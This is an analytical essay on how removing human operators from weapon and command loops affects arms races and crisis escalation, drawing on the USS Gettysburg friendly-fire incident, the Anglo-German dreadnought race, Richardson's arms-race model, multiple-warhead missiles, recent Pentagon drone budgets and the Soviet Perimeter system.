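# How replacing human operators with AI in weapon and command loops affects arms races and escalation

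## What operators do, and what changes when they are removed

Military automation is the transfer of tasks in war from people to machines. Two kinds matter most for relations between states. An armed force can take people off the platform (the ship, aircraft or vehicle that carries a weapon) and have them control it remotely. It can also take people out of the decision to fire. Either can happen without the other. For example, a remote pilot can decide every shot an uncrewed aircraft fires, while a warship with hundreds of sailors can carry a gun that fires by itself.

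For decades, armed forces have had weapons that can, under defined conditions, select and engage targets without a human. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a report by the US advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, names four kinds: Phalanx, a warship's last-line defensive gun; Aegis, the combat system of US cruisers and destroyers, which went to sea in 1983; Patriot, a land-based air-defence missile; and loitering munitions such as Harpy, which circle over an area until they find a target to dive into. It is still an open question whether the spread of such functions leads rival states to arm faster against each other, and whether it makes a crisis between them more likely to grow into a war. Any answer has to start from the work of the operator, the person who controls, approves or monitors a weapon's use, whether aboard it, at a remote station or in a command post.

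### One engagement, step by step

Operators repeatedly detect, identify, decide, fire and assess the result, a sequence called the decision loop. The Federation of American Scientists' *Introduction*, a textbook chapter on naval weapons, illustrates the loop by casting the reader as the tactical action officer on a US guided-missile cruiser off a hostile coast. This officer controls the ship's weapons in the captain's absence. On 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg went through the same steps in the Red Sea during an attack by Houthi forces from Yemen. It shot down one US Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet and narrowly missed another.

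People do some of their work before any target appears, by writing the rules that fix how the combat system responds to sensor reports. The US Navy calls these rules doctrine. Identification doctrine, for example, defines what further evidence the system needs before it counts a target as identified (Bath, 2020, *Overview of Platforms and Combat Systems*). *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)*, a US military specification for ships' technical manuals, describes people entering doctrine by hand to adjust and select the system's automated reactions. So a ship in automatic operation still carries out choices that people made before anyone had seen the aircraft.

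Detection is mostly machine work. In the textbook case, a receiver picks up a radar emission from the direction of the coast and matches it against stored signatures, and then the search radar finds a faint return on the same bearing. The officer tells the captain and keeps watching. No human team could match the radar, which can handle more than 100 targets at once, according to the U.S. Navy's *AEGIS Weapon System*. But people still affect which areas the ship's radar covers. The Gettysburg had to reduce its main radar's coverage until shortly before the shots because a helicopter was landing, according to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*.

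The next task is identification. The combat system keeps a "track" for each object, a running record of its position, speed, type and identity, and a person or machine must decide whether the object is an attacker, an airliner or a piece of debris. Unlike the textbook officer, the Gettysburg's watch team had bad data and did not know it. The ship's identification friend-or-foe system, which should have recognised the Super Hornets, was not working. Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) recounts that Link 16, the network ships and jets use to share positions, had been down for about three hours that evening. Observers aboard believed that all friendly aircraft had landed. The two jets returning to the carrier were tagged "unknown", and the crew mistook the first for a Houthi cruise missile. Breaking Defense (2025) reports that investigators also faulted the crew for relying too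 heavily on information from the ship's technology. This is close to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it.

Someone must then decide whether to fire. In the textbook example, the aircraft's radar stops sweeping and locks on to a single target, a sign that a missile launch is imminent. Under the rules of engagement, which state when a force may shoot, the officer reads this as hostile intent and selects a missile. This step takes more judgement than any other because the officer must infer a stranger's intent. On the Gettysburg the captain made the decision, and Navy investigators found it wrong given the information available to him. He had lost awareness of the situation, and his team could not help him regain it. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) lists among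 the causes a lack of "forceful backup", the navy's term for subordinates speaking up when a superior is about to make a mistake.

He also had little time. Houthi fire has in the past left sailors just seconds to decide, as Fortune (2024) noted on the day of the shootdown. Bath gives a simplified formula that helps to show what the seconds are worth. The chance that a ship destroys every attacker in a raid is

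$$P_{RA} = [1-(1-P_K)^{N_L}]^{N_T}$$

where $P_K$ is the chance that one layer of defence kills one attacker, $N_L$ is the number of layers and $N_T$ the number of attackers, with every shot independent of the others. Take five attackers and a 70 per cent chance per layer. With three layers the ship stops the whole raid 87 per cent of the time, with two layers 62 per cent, and with one layer 17 per cent. An officer who hesitates until the raid has passed the outermost layer has, on these assumptions, given away 25 percentage points. It is easy to see why Naval Sea Systems Command presents it as a merit of Aegis that its automation "minimizes operator dependency". Yet the same hesitation might well have saved the Super Hornet.

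In the textbook procedure, an officer authorises release once the computer has calculated where the missile and target will meet. Some missiles then home in on the target by themselves, while others need target data or steering commands from the ship during flight. The Gettysburg launched two missiles within about a minute. Someone on the radio circuit called "Stop shooting at us", and the carrier strike group's lawyer noticed friendly symbols on what had been taken for a cruise missile. Even so, almost five minutes passed before a battle watch captain gave an order to hold or cease fire.

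Assessment is the last step. The sensors follow the target as it falls, and the operator judges whether to shoot again. The crew of the first Super Hornet ejected and survived. The second missile passed one or two plane-lengths behind its target. The cruiser had also targeted a third jet but did not fire on it.

This case counts against treating a human decision as a safeguard in itself, since the captain had full authority and used it on the basis of false information. It is also a weak argument for taking him out of the loop. Software with the same broken identification data would have been just as misinformed, and whether it fired would have depended on doctrine that people wrote before the battle.

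### Where people are and what they may do

Operators differ in where they are and how much authority they have. An operator may be aboard the platform, at a remote station, or absent. An operator who initiates picks the target and orders the shot, while one who approves accepts or rejects what a decision-support system proposes. Both are in the loop, because the weapon cannot fire at a target until a person acts. An operator who monitors is on the loop, watching a weapon that fires by itself and able to stop it. If operators have no authority, humans are out of the loop and nobody can intervene once the weapon is active. An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action after activation, so it belongs in either of the two lower rows of the table.

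| Authority | People aboard | People at a remote station | Nobody present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initiate | Gettysburg's missiles, on the captain's order | MQ-9 Reaper drone | (impossible) |
| Approve | Ship Self-Defense System, recommending a shot | Patriot, semi-automatic mode | (impossible) |
| Monitor | Phalanx, automatic mode | Patriot, automatic mode | (impossible) |
| None | (no clear case) | (no clear case) | Harpy, after launch |

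The Ship Self-Defense System protects US aircraft carriers and amphibious ships. According to a fire-control training text, *Phalanx Close-in Weapon System (CIWS)*, it either displays a recommendation to engage or, in automatic mode, fires the weapons. One setting therefore determines whether the operator approves engagements or monitors them. Patriot counts as remote only in a modest sense, since its crew sits in a control station a short way from the launchers.

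A weapon can also move down the table during use. A sailor who nominally monitors a Phalanx but has no time to react has almost no authority over that engagement. A remotely piloted drone moves from the top row to the bottom if it loses its radio link and continues under its own software. Even in the bottom row, people keep some control because they choose when and where to launch. US rules on autonomous weapons, in the text annotated by Scharre (2023), call for "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will keep to the time and area its commander intended.

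The table also explains why studies of remotely piloted drones give little direct evidence about autonomous ones. Replacing a crewed aircraft with a remotely piloted drone changes the column but not the row, because the pilot has moved but a person still picks the target. A government's reaction to losing such a drone instead of a crewed aircraft is therefore evidence about the effect of avoiding casualties, not about the effect of software picking the target. Patriot and Aegis change the row but not the column, since their operators stay close by while their authority shrinks. An autonomous drone changes both, and the two effects cannot simply be added together. A government might react mildly to the loss of an autonomous drone but sharply if one carried out an attack that no person had ordered.

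### Escalation and stability

Escalation is a rise in the intensity or scope of a conflict. RAND's *Dangerous Thresholds*, a study for the US Air Force, counts a rise as escalation only if it crosses a threshold that at least one participant considers significant. Thresholds depend on the participants' perceptions, so two sides can disagree about whether escalation has taken place. The study distinguishes three mechanisms of escalation.

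Deliberate escalation is intended, as when Germany began unrestricted submarine warfare in the First World War to break a stalemate. This brought the United States into the war sooner than Germany had expected. Inadvertent escalation happens when an act is intended but nobody foresees its effect on the opponent. In 1995 NATO planners used cruise missiles against an air-defence site in Bosnia because the missiles suited the job, but Serbian and Bosnian Serb leaders saw their use as a major new step in the war. Accidental escalation comes from an act that nobody in authority intended. On 24 August 1940 German bombers hit London by mistake. Britain bombed Berlin the next night, which contributed to the German decision to begin the Blitz.

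Different kinds of escalation need different remedies. Threats may deter deliberate escalation, but they are useless against a commander who does not realise he is about to escalate. He needs information about how the other side will see his act. Reliable equipment, training and clear orders reduce accidents, but measures that deter a deliberate attack may make accidents more likely.

In practice, error and deliberate choice can combine to cause escalation. In August 1964, two US destroyers in the Gulf of Tonkin defended themselves for hours against attacks that never happened. The United States responded to the supposed attacks with air strikes on North Vietnam, and Congress authorised the president to use force. This sequence is probably more typical than a war that no leader chose. *Wars Are Not Accidents*, from the MIT Center for International Studies, points out that few wars have begun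 without policymakers' authorisation. Faulty weapons can cause an incident, but leaders usually still decide how to respond.

In the slower competition between states, a security dilemma arises when the steps one state takes to protect itself make another less secure, so that the other arms in turn. If a state buys armed uncrewed boats to guard its coast and its neighbour cannot tell whether they could also raid a harbour, the neighbour has reason to buy some too. The political scientist Robert Jervis argued that the danger depends on whether defensive weapons look different from offensive ones, and on whether attack or defence has the advantage. Sacks (2023), in *A Framework for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems Deterrence*, places the United States and China in the worst combination, because secrecy about autonomous weapons hides their purpose and the advantage goes to whoever moves first.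 That seems too sweeping for all autonomous weapons, since nobody is likely to mistake the short-range Phalanx gun for a means of invasion.

Crisis stability means that neither side gains by striking first in a crisis. In the 1980s, the political scientist Barry Posen described how a conventional war in Europe could undermine it. NATO attacks on Soviet radars and missile submarines might have made Moscow fear losing its ability to retaliate, and so tempted it to use nuclear weapons while it still could.

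Under arms-race stability, neither side has a strong incentive to build more or faster than the other. Two states whose missile submarines are safe from attack come close to this, because a few more missiles would give neither much advantage. Governments in an arms race usually have ample time to deliberate, unlike a watch officer, and RAND left arms races out of its study for that reason.

### Signals that cost something

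States in a crisis want to show resolve, but a state that is bluffing can make the same threats as one that is not. A costly signal is an act that shows resolve because a bluffer would be unwilling to do it. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) distinguishes two kinds. A leader sinks costs by spending money in advance that is lost whatever happens next, for instance on mobilising troops. A leader ties hands by arranging to suffer later for backing down, for instance by making a public promise that voters will punish him for breaking. *Introduction* (Reiter, 2025) recounts that the economist Thomas Schelling had already argued in the 1950s that states could make their commitments more credible by tying hands.

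In 1961 the United States sent an Army brigade to West Berlin to deter a Soviet attack. The deployment cost money at once, and the brigade also served as a tripwire force, a small force stationed where an attack would kill some of its members. The country that sends such a force hopes those deaths would commit it to fight. An uncrewed force in the same place would still cost money, but it would have no soldiers for an attack to kill.

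Sacks describes another way machines could commit a leader to respond. He imagines a naval blockade of autonomous vessels that will engage any foreign craft within a set distance, with the defender announcing that it has switched them to autonomous mode. If the weapons work as announced and the attacker knows it, the blockade is a tripwire. If they are unreliable but the attacker believes in them, the defender's bluff succeeds. An attacker who has not understood the signal has to guess, and if the weapons are also unpredictable, neither side knows what will happen when a craft comes within that distance. The weakness is that an attacker cannot see a software setting the way it could see a brigade in Berlin, and the defender could quietly change the setting back.

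Removing operators could therefore affect arms races and crises in four ways. First, with fewer of its own people at risk, a government risks less political damage by sending a force into danger, and its opponent may be more willing to shoot at that force. Second, if machines complete the decision loop faster than people, both sides may have less time to notice a mistake or call a halt. Third, a threat may be a weaker signal when it puts no lives at risk on the side making it, or a different kind of signal when it relies on a weapon's settings instead of a soldier's presence. Fourth, when no person decides about the individual target, nobody is there to question what the screen shows or answer a radio call.

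## Earlier arms races: battleships and multiple-warhead missiles

A government that wants more warships needs crews as well as money. If automation removes the need for crews, it may weaken one of the restraints on an arms race. Two earlier races are useful comparisons because they differed in how many people the added weapons required. From 1906 to 1914, Britain and Germany competed to build battleships, each of which needed around a thousand sailors. From about 1970, the United States, and then the Soviet Union, put several warheads on each long-range missile, and the extra warheads needed almost no extra people.

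### The battleship race, 1906 to 1914

Germany began expanding its navy under laws of 1898 and 1900. Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz planned a fleet two-thirds the size of Britain's. He hoped it would deter a British attack and push Britain into accepting Germany as an equal world power, according to 1914-1918-online's *Naval Race between Germany and Great Britain, 1898-1912* (2015). For several years British planners worried more about France and Russia than about Germany.

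In February 1906 Britain launched HMS Dreadnought, a turbine-driven battleship with ten 12-inch guns. It outclassed every older battleship, including Britain's own, so Britain immediately lost part of its lead. Germany's 1906 navy law provided for three large ships a year, and its 1908 law raised this to four a year for four years.

The British reaction in 1909 was based partly on a mistake. The naval attaché in Berlin had reported that Germany was building an extra battleship. In fact, a shipyard had asked for an early contract on a ship planned for 1909 because it wanted to avoid laying off workers in Danzig. The British public demanded eight new dreadnoughts, the name by then for this type of battleship. The cabinet compromised on four at once and four more if needed, and Britain built all eight.

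According to the History Learning Site's year-by-year table, Germany added seven dreadnought battleships in 1908 and 1909 and Britain added four, but from 1910 to 1914 Britain added 21 and Germany ten. Counting battlecruisers (faster ships with thinner armour) and ships still under construction, Britain entered the war with 45 and Germany with 26. Germany's total was 58 per cent of Britain's, well short of Tirpitz's two-thirds target.

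The ships also became more expensive. Dreadnought cost £1.85 million and HMS Queen Elizabeth, planned in 1912, cost £4 million, according to Churchill Archives Centre's *Exercise 4*, a teaching pack. Crews grew more slowly. Dreadnought had over 800 men (Spartacus Educational's *Dreadnoughts and the First World War*), while Germany's König class, built from 1911, had 1,136. Crews of that size for all 26 German ships would have taken about 29,500 men, or 37 per cent of the roughly 79,000 in the German navy in 1914. This overestimates the number, since older ships had smaller crews and some ships were unfinished, but it shows that crewing the ships was a serious demand on the navy's manpower.

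Even so, Germany ran short of money before it ran short of sailors. Britain paid for its ships with new taxes in the "People's Budget" of 1909, which set off a constitutional crisis. German governments found it much harder to raise taxes, and a growing number of critics wanted to spend on the army instead. Russia's expansion of its own army strengthened their case. In February 1912 the British war secretary, Richard Haldane, went to Berlin to explore a deal. Germany wanted a promise of British neutrality in return for accepting British superiority at sea, but Britain already had that superiority and saw no reason to make concessions for it. From then on Germany gave priority to its army, and the naval race slowed without an agreement.

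This history gives only weak support to the idea that crews restrain arms races. Sailors' pay, food and training added to the cost of the naval race, but a Queen Elizabeth that needed no sailors would still have cost £4 million to build. 1914-1918-online concludes that the naval race did not cause the decision for war in 1914, although it left both countries more hostile and suspicious.

### Richardson's model

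Lewis Fry Richardson, a Quaker physicist who also did pioneering work on the mathematics of weather, began to write equations for the causes of war while serving in an ambulance unit in the First World War. His arms race model consists of two of them, which Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, gives as

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = ky - ax + g$$

$$\frac{dy}{dt} = lx - by + h$$

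Here $x$ and $y$ are the two countries' levels of arms, and the left-hand sides are how fast those levels change. The coefficient $k$ measures how strongly the first country reacts to the other's arms. The coefficient $a$ measures "fatigue", or how much the burden of the first country's existing arms holds it back from adding more. The constant $g$ represents grievances that would lead it to arm even against an unarmed rival. The corresponding terms for the second country are $l$, $b$ and $h$.

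*Richardsonian Models of War Psychology*, a set of lecture notes, derives the condition for both sides' arms to settle at levels where neither changes. The product of the two sides' fatigue coefficients, $ab$, must be greater than the product of their coefficients for reacting to each other, $kl$.

Suppose that the two countries are identical and start with equal arms. Then $x$ and $y$ stay equal and the equilibrium is

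$$x^* = \frac{g}{a-k}$$

If $k$ is 0.3 per year and $g$ is 10 units of arms per year, each country settles at 50 units (10/0.2) when $a = 0.5$ and at 100 units when $a = 0.4$. When $a = 0.3$, there is no equilibrium, because fatigue exactly cancels the reaction to the rival and each side adds 10 units every year. When $a$ is below 0.3, growth speeds up every year.

In this model, crews are part of the burden of having arms, so replacing them with automation lowers the fatigue coefficient $a$. If $a$ is 0.5 and crews account for a fifth of it, removing them doubles the equilibrium level of arms. If they account for two-fifths, removing them leaves no equilibrium. The effect is smaller when the two countries start further from that point. Lowering $a$ from 2.0 to 1.9, the same absolute cut as from 0.5 to 0.4, raises arms by only about 6 per cent.

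But this result depends on what $a$ means, and Richardson's equations leave room for other readings. Smith points out that $a$ could also be the speed at which a government moves towards a level of arms it wants, or a measure of bureaucratic inertia. Take the speed reading. With $a = 0.5$, the equation for the first country can be rewritten as

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = 0.5\,(0.6y + 20 - x)$$

The government wants 0.6 units for each unit its rival has, plus 20, and each year it closes the gap between what it has and what it wants at a rate of 0.5. If automation lets it build twice as fast, that rate rises to 1.0, but the number of units it wants for any given rival arsenal doesn't change. Both countries still end up at 50 units, only sooner. The same equations can therefore produce a runaway race or no lasting change, depending on how one interprets a single parameter.

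Richardson tested his model on the defence budgets of two opposing alliances, France with Russia and Germany with Austria-Hungary. Their combined spending rose from £199 million in 1909 to £289 million in 1913. Richardson assumed that both alliances had the same coefficients and plotted the yearly increase in the total against the total itself. The points lay almost on a straight line with a slope of 0.73 per year, which on his assumptions means that $k$ exceeded $a$ by 0.73 and the race was unstable. He called the fit "marvelously good", but there were only four points, and almost any smooth, accelerating series would have looked good on such a plot.

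Britain is also missing from this test, so it provides little evidence about the battleship race. Germany's defence budget, however, rose 40 per cent, from £68.2 million in 1912 to £95.4 million in 1913, just as its naval effort was slackening. An observer who counted only battleships would have seen restraint and missed the rise in overall spending.

Smith reports that surveys of later research mostly find limited evidence that stable equations like the model's describe how countries' military spending interacts. India and Pakistan fitted the model better than most between 1962 and 1997, but the relationship seems to have broken down at about the time both became nuclear powers. Even with better data, it would be hard to tell whether two countries are reacting to each other, because their military spending can also grow exponentially if each has an arms industry that pushes for more or if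 both are reacting to a third country.

Richardson described the equations as "what people would do if they did not stop to think". They don't model the decision to go to war, and he noted that historians mentioned an arms race before only 10 of 84 wars between 1820 and 1929. The model is still useful for stating exactly what would have to be true for crewless weapons to cause a runaway race, but it gives no reason to think that they will.

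### Multiple-warhead missiles

Two countries can be in Richardson's equilibrium and still each have a strong reason to attack. The model doesn't capture this because it includes only the quantity of arms, not what they can do to the other side's weapons. Missiles with several warheads show why that effect matters.

Strategists call the warheads multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles, or MIRVs, because each can strike a different target. The United States first tested the Minuteman III, which carried three warheads, in 1968 and began deploying it in 1970. The American Peacekeeper missile, which entered service in 1986, carried ten.

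In a simple example, two rivals each have 100 missiles in underground silos, and a warhead has an 80 per cent chance of destroying the silo it is aimed at. If each missile has one warhead, an attacker who fires everything destroys about 80 silos, leaving itself with no missiles and its victim with about 20. If each missile has ten warheads, the attacker can aim two at every silo by firing only 20 missiles, and each silo has a 4 per cent chance (0.2 × 0.2) of surviving both.

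| | One warhead per missile | Ten warheads per missile |
|---|---|---|
| Missiles the attacker fires | 100 | 20 |
| Silos it destroys, on average | 80 | 96 |
| Missiles the attacker has left | 0 | 80 |
| Missiles the victim has left | 20 | 4 |

The two sides start equal in both cases, but after the attack, the attacker with single warheads has disarmed itself, while the attacker with multiple warheads has 800 warheads against 40. In general, a missile with $m$ warheads, each with a chance $p$ of destroying a different silo, destroys $mp$ missiles on average. A first strike therefore uses fewer missiles than it destroys whenever $mp$ is greater than one. A missile with a single warhead cannot do this because $p$ cannot exceed one, but at 80 per cent accuracy, two warheads per missile are enough.

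Crisis stability suffers because both sides can do this arithmetic. A leader who does not want war may still fear that the other side will strike first, and may conclude that it is better to fire than to lose 96 of 100 missiles. A country under attack could instead launch on warning, while the enemy warheads are still in the air, but its leaders would have perhaps half an hour to detect the attack, check the warning and decide.

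The example omits, among other things, the missiles both superpowers carried on submarines. An attacker could not reliably find the submarines, so even a successful strike on the silos would have invited devastating retaliation. Multiple warheads therefore made a first strike more tempting, but still not sensible. The two governments were nevertheless concerned enough to sign a treaty in 1993 banning multiple warheads on land-based missiles. Russia abandoned the treaty in 2002.

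The danger of multiple-warhead missiles came from how much an attacker could destroy relative to what it used up, not from removing a crew, since missiles never carried one. The same ratio matters for autonomous weapons. If a few cheap drones could destroy many expensive aircraft parked at an airbase, the side that attacked first would gain a great deal, whether or not a person was steering the drones. If both sides scattered large numbers of small drones over a wide area, neither could destroy all of the other's at once, and the temptation to attack first would be weaker. Autonomy matters here mainly because it may allow one side to use far more drones at once than it has pilots to fly.

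### How autonomous weapons differ

| | Battleships | Multiple-warhead missiles | Autonomous weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit of comparison | Ships | Warheads | None agreed |
| What rivals can see | Ships in the yard | Silos, but not the warheads inside a missile | The vehicle, but not its software |
| Who can obtain them | States that can afford large warships | Nuclear-armed states | Many states, and some armed groups |
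| Do trained people limit numbers? | Yes | Hardly | Less than for crewed weapons |

Tirpitz could aim for a fleet two-thirds the size of Britain's, and Britain could aim to match the next two largest navies combined, because everyone agreed on what to count. A government can't set a similar target for autonomy, because the same drone may need a pilot for every shot today and select its own targets after a software update. Counting drones therefore mixes remotely controlled weapons with autonomous ones, and spending figures also include spare parts, training and defences against drones. Applying Richardson's model to autonomy requires choosing an $x$, and there is no good candidate.

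Secrecy could speed up an arms race or slow it down. Britain overreacted to a battleship contract in 1909, even though battleships are among the hardest weapons to hide. Governments that cannot inspect each other's software can make such mistakes more easily, and cautious planners will tend to assume the worst. But a government cannot react to an improvement it has not noticed. Hidden software might therefore raise or lower Richardson's $k$.

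Military AI also spreads differently from battleships. Dreadnoughts reached South America within a few years, but each one cost millions of pounds. Low-cost drones are already saturating international markets, according to DefenseScoop (2026). Not all of these drones are autonomous, but buyers can add software to them.

A larger number of rivals may matter as much as cheaper weapons. Smith notes that three countries can be unstable together even when each pair would be stable alone. In the worked example, two countries with $k = 0.3$, $a = 0.5$ and $g = 10$ settle at 50 units each. If a third identical country joins and each reacts to both of the others, the combined reaction is 0.6, which exceeds the fatigue of 0.5, so arms grow without limit. Adding a rival has the same effect as removing crews did in the earlier example, even though no country's costs have changed.

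A remote pilot can still usually fly only one aircraft at a time, so the number of trained operators limits the number of weapons in use. Taking people out of the decision to fire can loosen this limit, because one person might then supervise many weapons, or no particular weapon. People still have to maintain the weapons, plan their missions and get them to the front. Ars Technica's *Pentagon wants $54B for drones, more than most nations’ military budgets* (2026) reports that the US defence budget request discussed below includes money to train drone operators, which suggests that planners don't expect to do without them soon.

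### Is military AI an arms race?

Politicians often take it for granted that there is an AI arms race. At a Democratic presidential debate in 2019, Andrew Yang said the United States was potentially "losing the AI arms race to China", citing China's access to data and its investment in AI research (Carnegie Endowment, 2019). Some specialists dislike the phrase, partly because data and research investment are not weapons.

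"There is no AI arms race," writes Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021). Part of his case concerns the scale of spending. In a later interview with Luisa Rodriguez, he put AI at roughly 1 per cent of the US defence budget and described the US–Chinese contest as an "adoption competition", won by the country whose organisations make the best use of the technology. A passage of his article that CNAS (2021) reproduces draws on an older precedent, in which European states turned economic advantages into military power and by 1914 occupied or controlled over 80 per cent of the world's land. On this view, counting a rival's AI weapons may be a poor way to judge who is ahead.

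Scharre warns that people may lose control of military AI, that it may speed up war, and that states which believe they are in a race may skimp on testing. According to a *Foreign Affairs* article from CNAS (2019), the danger lies in the perception of a race, which could lead everyone to deploy unsafe systems. Calling the competition an arms race might therefore encourage states to behave as if they were in one. Scharre also told TIME that a lack of national or international coordination could lead to a dangerous arms race.

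One reply to Scharre is that an arms race need not involve a minimum level of spending. Smith defines arms races as enduring rivalries between hostile powers that lead them to acquire military capability competitively, so the United States and China could meet the definition with 1 per cent of a budget. Peter J. Quaranto, who is looking for alternatives to a race, reports that many members of the national security elite think one has begun and must be won. If such people decide what to buy, this belief may shape their purchases even if scholars would not call the result an arms race.

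Recent budgets pose the more serious challenge. For fiscal year 2026 the Pentagon sought $13.4 billion for autonomous systems and $3.1 billion for defences against drones, already a large increase. In April 2026 it asked for $53.6 billion for autonomy, drones and supporting logistics in fiscal year 2027, plus $21 billion for munitions, counter-drone technology and advanced systems such as uncrewed combat aircraft. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026) puts the total at $75 billion, or 5 per cent of a $1.5 trillion request. The budget of one office, the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, would grow about 240-fold, from $225.9 million to $54.6 billion.

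Some of this increase must come from moving existing programmes under a new heading, since a Pentagon official told Task & Purpose that the request combines all uncrewed efforts for the first time, including procurement, maintenance and training. Only $1 billion of the group's $54.6 billion was in the regular budget, according to Breaking Defense (2026). The rest depended on a separate congressional procedure whose outcome Defense One (2026) described as uncertain. The armed forces also had no established doctrine for fighting with swarms, so even full funding would not have given them a usable force immediately.

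The figures weaken Scharre's argument from small budgets but do not refute it. His 1 per cent was for AI, whereas the $75 billion also covers remotely piloted drones, ammunition and defences against drones. The figures are also only one country's plans. Showing an arms race in Richardson's sense would require comparable Chinese figures and evidence that each government was responding to the other. Some of the American spending has another explanation, because cheap, widely available drones now threaten US bases and troops. The Pentagon would have reason to buy defences against them even if China bought nothing.

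## Automating nuclear retaliation: the Soviet Perimeter system and the 1983 false alarm

A government that fears losing its missiles to a first strike can launch on warning and risk acting on a false alarm. It can instead make sure that its missiles will still fire after the attack, even if everyone authorized to give the order is dead. The Soviet Union built a system for this late in the Cold War, called Perimeter but better known in the West as the Dead Hand. No other state is known to have gone as far towards removing people from the decision to use nuclear weapons.

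### How Perimeter worked

The system was off in peacetime. A senior official would have switched it on in a crisis, according to a *Wired* article quoted in IEEE Spectrum's *Russia's Doomsday Device Supposedly Still Active and Being Upgraded*. Bruce Blair, a former American missile launch officer, made the system public in 1993. He believed the Kremlin would activate it by sending a code to a bunker south of Moscow, The Independent reported at the time.

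Once active, the system monitored seismic, radiation and air-pressure sensors for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it found any, it checked for a working communications link to the Soviet leadership, which would mean the leaders could presumably still give the launch order themselves. If there was no link, the system treated the leaders as dead and passed launch authority to a lower-level official in a protected bunker (Schwartz and Horowitz, *Delegating Destruction*, 2026). According to *Strangelove redux* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2019), there were three officers in the bunker.

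This crew would have fired the main missile force indirectly, by launching a few command rockets from silos that, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, could withstand the blast and electromagnetic pulse of a nuclear explosion. In flight, the rockets would have radioed coded launch orders to whatever missiles had survived. Blocking a transmitter passing overhead would have been harder for an attacker than cutting the cables between Moscow and a silo in Siberia.

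### How automatic it was

Much of the evidence comes from former Soviet officers and engineers whom a Pentagon contractor interviewed as the Cold War ended, and they contradict each other. *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995) records a conversation in which Viktor Surikov, a former deputy director of a Soviet missile research institute, said that he and his staff had designed a trigger to launch the command rockets automatically if the leaders were dead or out of contact. The head of his institute and the Communist Party secretary for military industry approved the design. But Marshal Sergei Akhromeev, apparently by then chief of the General Staff, rejected it on the advice of General Varfolomei Korobushin, and the trigger never went into service.

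General Andrian Danilevich likewise said that the Soviet Union had explored automatic systems and stopped because they were too dangerous and unreliable. Several others said that the automatic trigger did exist and was meant for use in crises (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009, *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*). One of them, General Korobushin, told interviewers in 1992 that nobody would need to push a button, though by Surikov's account he had argued against the trigger. Based on such testimony, *The Dead Hand* (2009) raises the possibility that the system was fully automatic.

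Surikov seems more believable than Korobushin. Surikov said his own design had never gone into service, and an engineer has no obvious motive to make that up. Korobushin may have had a motive to exaggerate, because he was telling an American that US plans to target the Soviet leadership would have been futile. Both interviews survive only as summaries written from notes, so some doubt remains, but the Soviet Union most likely deployed Perimeter with a crew and never deployed the crewless version.

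A leader therefore still had to switch the system on, and the duty crew still had to launch the command rockets. But the crew was badly placed to use its judgement, because most of what it knew about the attack would have come from the system that had just given it authority, and it would have had no superior to ask. Once the surviving missiles had launched, nobody could have called them back.

### Giving leaders time to wait

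The best argument for Perimeter is that it made it safer for Soviet leaders to do nothing. Surikov said that those who understood the Soviet forces did not believe the forces could absorb an American attack and respond effectively, so the basic posture was to strike first if an attack seemed to be coming. Launching on warning was a less attractive fallback, and it left little time. Korobushin said satellites would detect American missiles about 30 minutes before impact, but commanders would not consider the attack confirmed until radar detected them, about 14 minutes before impact.

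Two Russian sources for the *Wired* article, Yarynich and Zheleznyakov, said Perimeter was meant to restrain the Soviet Union's own leaders. WarfareSims' *Perimeter, again* reproduces the passage in which they explain that a leader who knew retaliation was guaranteed would have less reason to launch too early.

A simple calculation shows how this could work. Let $q$ be the probability, in a leader's judgement, that an alarm is real, and let $L$ be the chance that waiting would cost the country its ability to retaliate if it is. Suppose that the leader considers losing that ability exactly as bad as launching on a false alarm. Launching then looks better than waiting when $qL$ is greater than $1-q$, or

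$$q > \frac{1}{1+L}$$

If $L$ is 0.9, the leader launches once the alarm seems more than 53 per cent likely to be real. If a guaranteed response lowers $L$ to 0.1, the threshold rises to 91 per cent. A leader who thinks a mistaken launch would be much worse than a failure to retaliate has higher thresholds in both cases, but a lower $L$ still favours waiting.

Missile submarines, stronger silos, and command rockets launched on a living leader's order also lower $L$, without automating the decision to retaliate. Burr and Savranskaya report that Soviet political leaders asked for several such improvements to make retaliation a realistic option. Automation helps only if the leaders are likely to die before they can give an order.

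### Secrecy and false triggers

Perimeter could not deter American leaders who had never heard of it, though it could reassure the Soviet leaders who knew about it. In its account of Perimeter, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists quotes the title character of Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove* telling the Soviet ambassador that a secret doomsday machine is pointless. Even years after Blair's disclosure, when a journalist told the former CIA director James Woolsey that the Soviet Union had built such a device, Woolsey replied, "I hope to God the Soviets were more sensible than that."

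Secrecy also made inadvertent escalation more likely. From 1980, published accounts of US nuclear strategy suggested early strikes on the Soviet leadership and its command posts. A strike meant to paralyse the Soviet response could have met both of Perimeter's conditions, an explosion and a broken link, and led to the launch of every surviving missile. American planners could not take this risk into account because they did not know about Perimeter.

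When the interviewers asked Korobushin whether an earthquake could trigger the system, he answered that it was off except in a crisis. That greatly reduces the time in which a fault could do harm, but it leaves the system running when leaders are most afraid and forces are on alert. The two conditions are also not fully independent, because one accidental nuclear explosion near Moscow could both set off the sensors and cut the links.

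### Commitment by removing human choice

A threat to attack another nuclear power is hard to believe because carrying it out would probably be suicidal. Schelling's solution was for a state to limit its own ability to back down, in the extreme case by handing the decision to an automatic device he called a "little black box". Johnson (2023), in *Nuclear Brinkmanship in AI-Enabled Warfare*, writes that the more automatic the box is, the less reason an enemy has to test its owner's resolve, but that the box will also start a war if the wrong combination of events occurs on an ordinary day. Johnson adds that a threat outside either side's control may be easier to yield to, since backing down is then less of a defeat in a contest of wills.

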